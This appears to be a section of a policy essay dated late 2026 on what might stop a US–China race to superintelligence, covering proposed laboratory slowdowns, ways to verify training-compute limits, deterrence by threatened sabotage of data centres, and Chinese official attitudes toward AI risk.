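Some of the strongest calls for delay have come from inside AI companies. In *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter published on 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown in September, with support from Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei outlined a law for the leading laboratories:

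- Companies would have to assess the risks of their models and let outsiders test them.
- Independent evaluators would work inside the laboratories.
- The government could block a risky training run.
- A company with a much stronger new model would wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one.

Amodei opposes a general pause. Congress had not passed the plan by early December. Axios reported at that time that David Sacks had called it "regulatory capture", meaning rules that benefit the companies they are supposed to restrain.

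The waiting period is the part most likely to delay an intelligence explosion, because it interrupts the loop in which each model speeds up work on the next. The obvious objection is that Chinese companies would catch up while American ones waited. In September, Beijing rejected American calls to slow down, so for now only American companies would be waiting.

Suppose a new model would double the pace of a company's research, but the company waits 90 days before using it. In those 90 days, it does half the work it could have done with the model. Making up the missing work at the doubled pace takes 45 days, so the wait sets the company back 45 days. Four such waits would set it back about six months. American companies were about seven months ahead in mid-2026, so they would lose most of their lead if Chinese companies kept to their own schedule. But if each model raised the pace by only a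 fifth, each wait would set a company back 15 days, and four would set it back two months.

The actual disadvantage to the United States could be even smaller, because Chinese laboratories would have fewer new American models to copy. But if an American company could sell its new model during the wait, a Chinese laboratory with a fake account could use the model for AI research before the company did.

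A larger American lead could delay a race by giving the United States time to wait. The tighter chip controls that Anthropic wants could widen the lead, but they might also make a joint slowdown harder to negotiate. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consulting firm DGA Group, argues in Domino Theory's *How chip export controls might factor into the U.S.-China AI safety dialogue* that Anthropic's strategy would make technical talks on safety harder. Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations would consider loosening the controls in exchange for a safety pact. The Shenzhen meeting went ahead despite the new chip limits, which suggests that controls needn't end the talks, but a pact that required China to limit its own laboratories would be much harder to reach.

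Amodei's law would probably postpone a race if it delayed the advances that would alarm governments. It could also bring one closer, because evaluators inside the laboratories would tell officials much sooner if an intelligence explosion had begun, and a government with the power to stop a training run would have more of what it needed to direct one. The law wouldn't change what officials thought they could gain by winning a race.

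### How could each side check?

A mutual slowdown would answer the objection about catching up, but each government would want proof that the other was complying. They would need to do roughly four things:

1. Agree on a limit that inspectors can measure, such as the amount of computation in a single training run.
2. Declare their AI chips and data centres, and let the other side check the declarations against sales records.
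3. Check what the declared chips are doing. Yonadav Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes that chips save occasional copies of a model during training. The developer would also keep records of the run, so that inspectors could test whether the records and the copies matched.
4. Search for undeclared sites, using satellite images, electricity use, spies and whistleblowers.

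Large training runs are the easiest thing to police because they need so many chips. A run that takes three months on a country's best cluster would take about 30 months at a hidden site with a tenth of the computing power, which would give inspectors time to find the site. But better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given result, so the two governments would have to keep lowering the limit on computing power for training. Counting the chips in China would also be difficult, since some were smuggled in and Chinese factories make others.

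Amodei's waiting period would be much harder to verify between rivals. A company uses the same chips to answer customers' questions and to run the AI agents that do its research, so inspectors would need to see what the agents were working on. That would expose some of the company's most valuable secrets, and officials on both sides might refuse for that reason alone.

The United States and China could start with a limit that outsiders can check from a distance. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests because they couldn't agree on inspections. An AI pact might similarly cover only the largest training runs. It would slow a race, but would be much easier to get around if automated research came to depend mainly on many small experiments.

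Neither September text provides for inspections. Tools to enforce an agreement would take time to build, so the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* had good reason to ask for them before one existed.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival

Fear might keep the peace without any agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then the head of Scale AI, describe what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. The name alludes to mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither side would start a nuclear war because both would be destroyed. Their reasoning is:

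1. If one state is about to build superintelligence, its rivals face disaster either way. The state might use it to dominate them, or might lose control of it.
2. The rivals would therefore sabotage the project. They could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs, and go as far as bombing data centres or power plants.
3. Data centres are large and vulnerable, so sabotage is much easier than defence.
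4. Each state knows this, so none makes an open bid for superintelligence.

Hendrycks and colleagues think the great powers are already roughly in this situation. To make it more stable, they want governments to be clear about how they would escalate, build data centres away from cities, and let rivals see more of what they are doing.

If the threat of sabotage works, it removes much of the motive for a race. A government gains little from spending $100 billion a year on a project that its rival will wreck just before it succeeds. But the threat wouldn't stop ordinary progress by companies, and superintelligence might emerge from that progress without giving a rival an obvious moment to strike.

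Critics doubt that governments would know when to act. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that a state could miss a real breakthrough, especially one that came from better algorithms, or attack because of a false alarm. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that waiting until AI is improving itself would leave too little time, and that states need earlier and clearer limits. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that states don't need perfect information, because a project involving so many people and computers would be hard to hide from spies.

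That reply is fairly convincing for a crash programme as large as the Manhattan Project, but less so for a company that already runs huge data centres for its customers. A spy might learn that the company is using AI to improve AI, but Anthropic and Zhipu openly say they do this, and it is hard to tell how much of that work should count as a bid for superintelligence.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence also fails because the timing differs. A nuclear power threatens to strike back after an attack, when there is little doubt about what happened. A government that relies on sabotage has to act first, perhaps against a project that would have failed or done no harm, and the target country may have nuclear weapons.

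Past attacks on nuclear programmes suggest that sabotage can have only a temporary effect, or even backfire. Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them and later installed many more. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. *Revisiting Osirak* (Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) found that the attack led Iraq to begin a secret and much more determined effort to build a bomb. An attack on a Chinese or American data centre could likewise start the race it was meant to prevent, with both governments moving their work into secret programmes.

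Deterrence may discourage the most open kind of race, and an attack could cause some delay. But deterrence depends on each side judging the other correctly when both have the most to hide. Its failure could also do more damage than the failure of any other force that might prevent a race.

### Wanting something else

If Beijing keeps prioritizing widespread use of AI over reaching superintelligence first, China has no motive to race, and preventing a two-sided race requires no treaty or inspections. Washington may also lack a motive, as long as its officials define winning as selling chips and software to most of the world.

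The Communist Party's fear of losing control of AI, which *Qiushi* made public in November, is a different reason to hold back. A government that merely prefers useful AI might pursue superintelligence if it began to look useful, but a government that fears superintelligence has less reason to build it, even if it would be powerful.

People close to Chinese policy were expressing similar fears before the article appeared. The newsletter aisafetychina reports that at the Munich Security Conference in February 2026, Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, called for cooperation on catastrophic risks from AI. Just before the May summit, *People's Daily* listed AI safety with climate change as a challenge that China and the United States share. Tsinghua CISS, an international security centre at a leading Beijing university, believes the heads of AI laboratories in both countries are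 beginning to agree that safety is important. None of them can commit the Chinese government, but their statements make it easier for Chinese leaders to choose restraint without looking weak.

Fear could also push Beijing toward a race. Leaders who thought that superintelligence was coming anyway might prefer a Chinese one under the Party's supervision to an American one. Even if the Party took over China's leading laboratories only to stop anyone from building a dangerous system, the move could alarm Washington, where analysts might mistake it for the start of a race.

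| Force | Main effect if it works | State in December 2026 | What could undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talks and the incident channel | Postpones a race and lowers its intensity | Agreed but not binding | A trade dispute, or a crisis in which nobody answers |
| Slowing by American companies | Postpones a race | Proposed but not law | A Chinese model that catches up |
| A verified mutual slowdown | Postpones a race and lowers its intensity | No system of inspection | Hidden chips, or research too small to detect |
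| The threat of sabotage | Removes the motive for an open bid | A theory that nobody has tested | A false alarm, or an attack that fails |
| Beijing's preference for adoption | Removes China's motive | In effect, on public evidence | Belief that an American lead will become permanent |
| The Party's fear of losing control | Weakens China's motive | Visible in official statements | Belief that superintelligence is coming anyway |

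Several of these forces could stop holding back a race at the same time. If an American laboratory showed unmistakably that its AI was improving itself, Beijing's preference for adopting AI would look complacent, and American companies would face more pressure not to wait. Talks would have to move much faster than they have since May to prevent a race. The Party might become more afraid of losing control, but it would also worry more about coming second to the United States.
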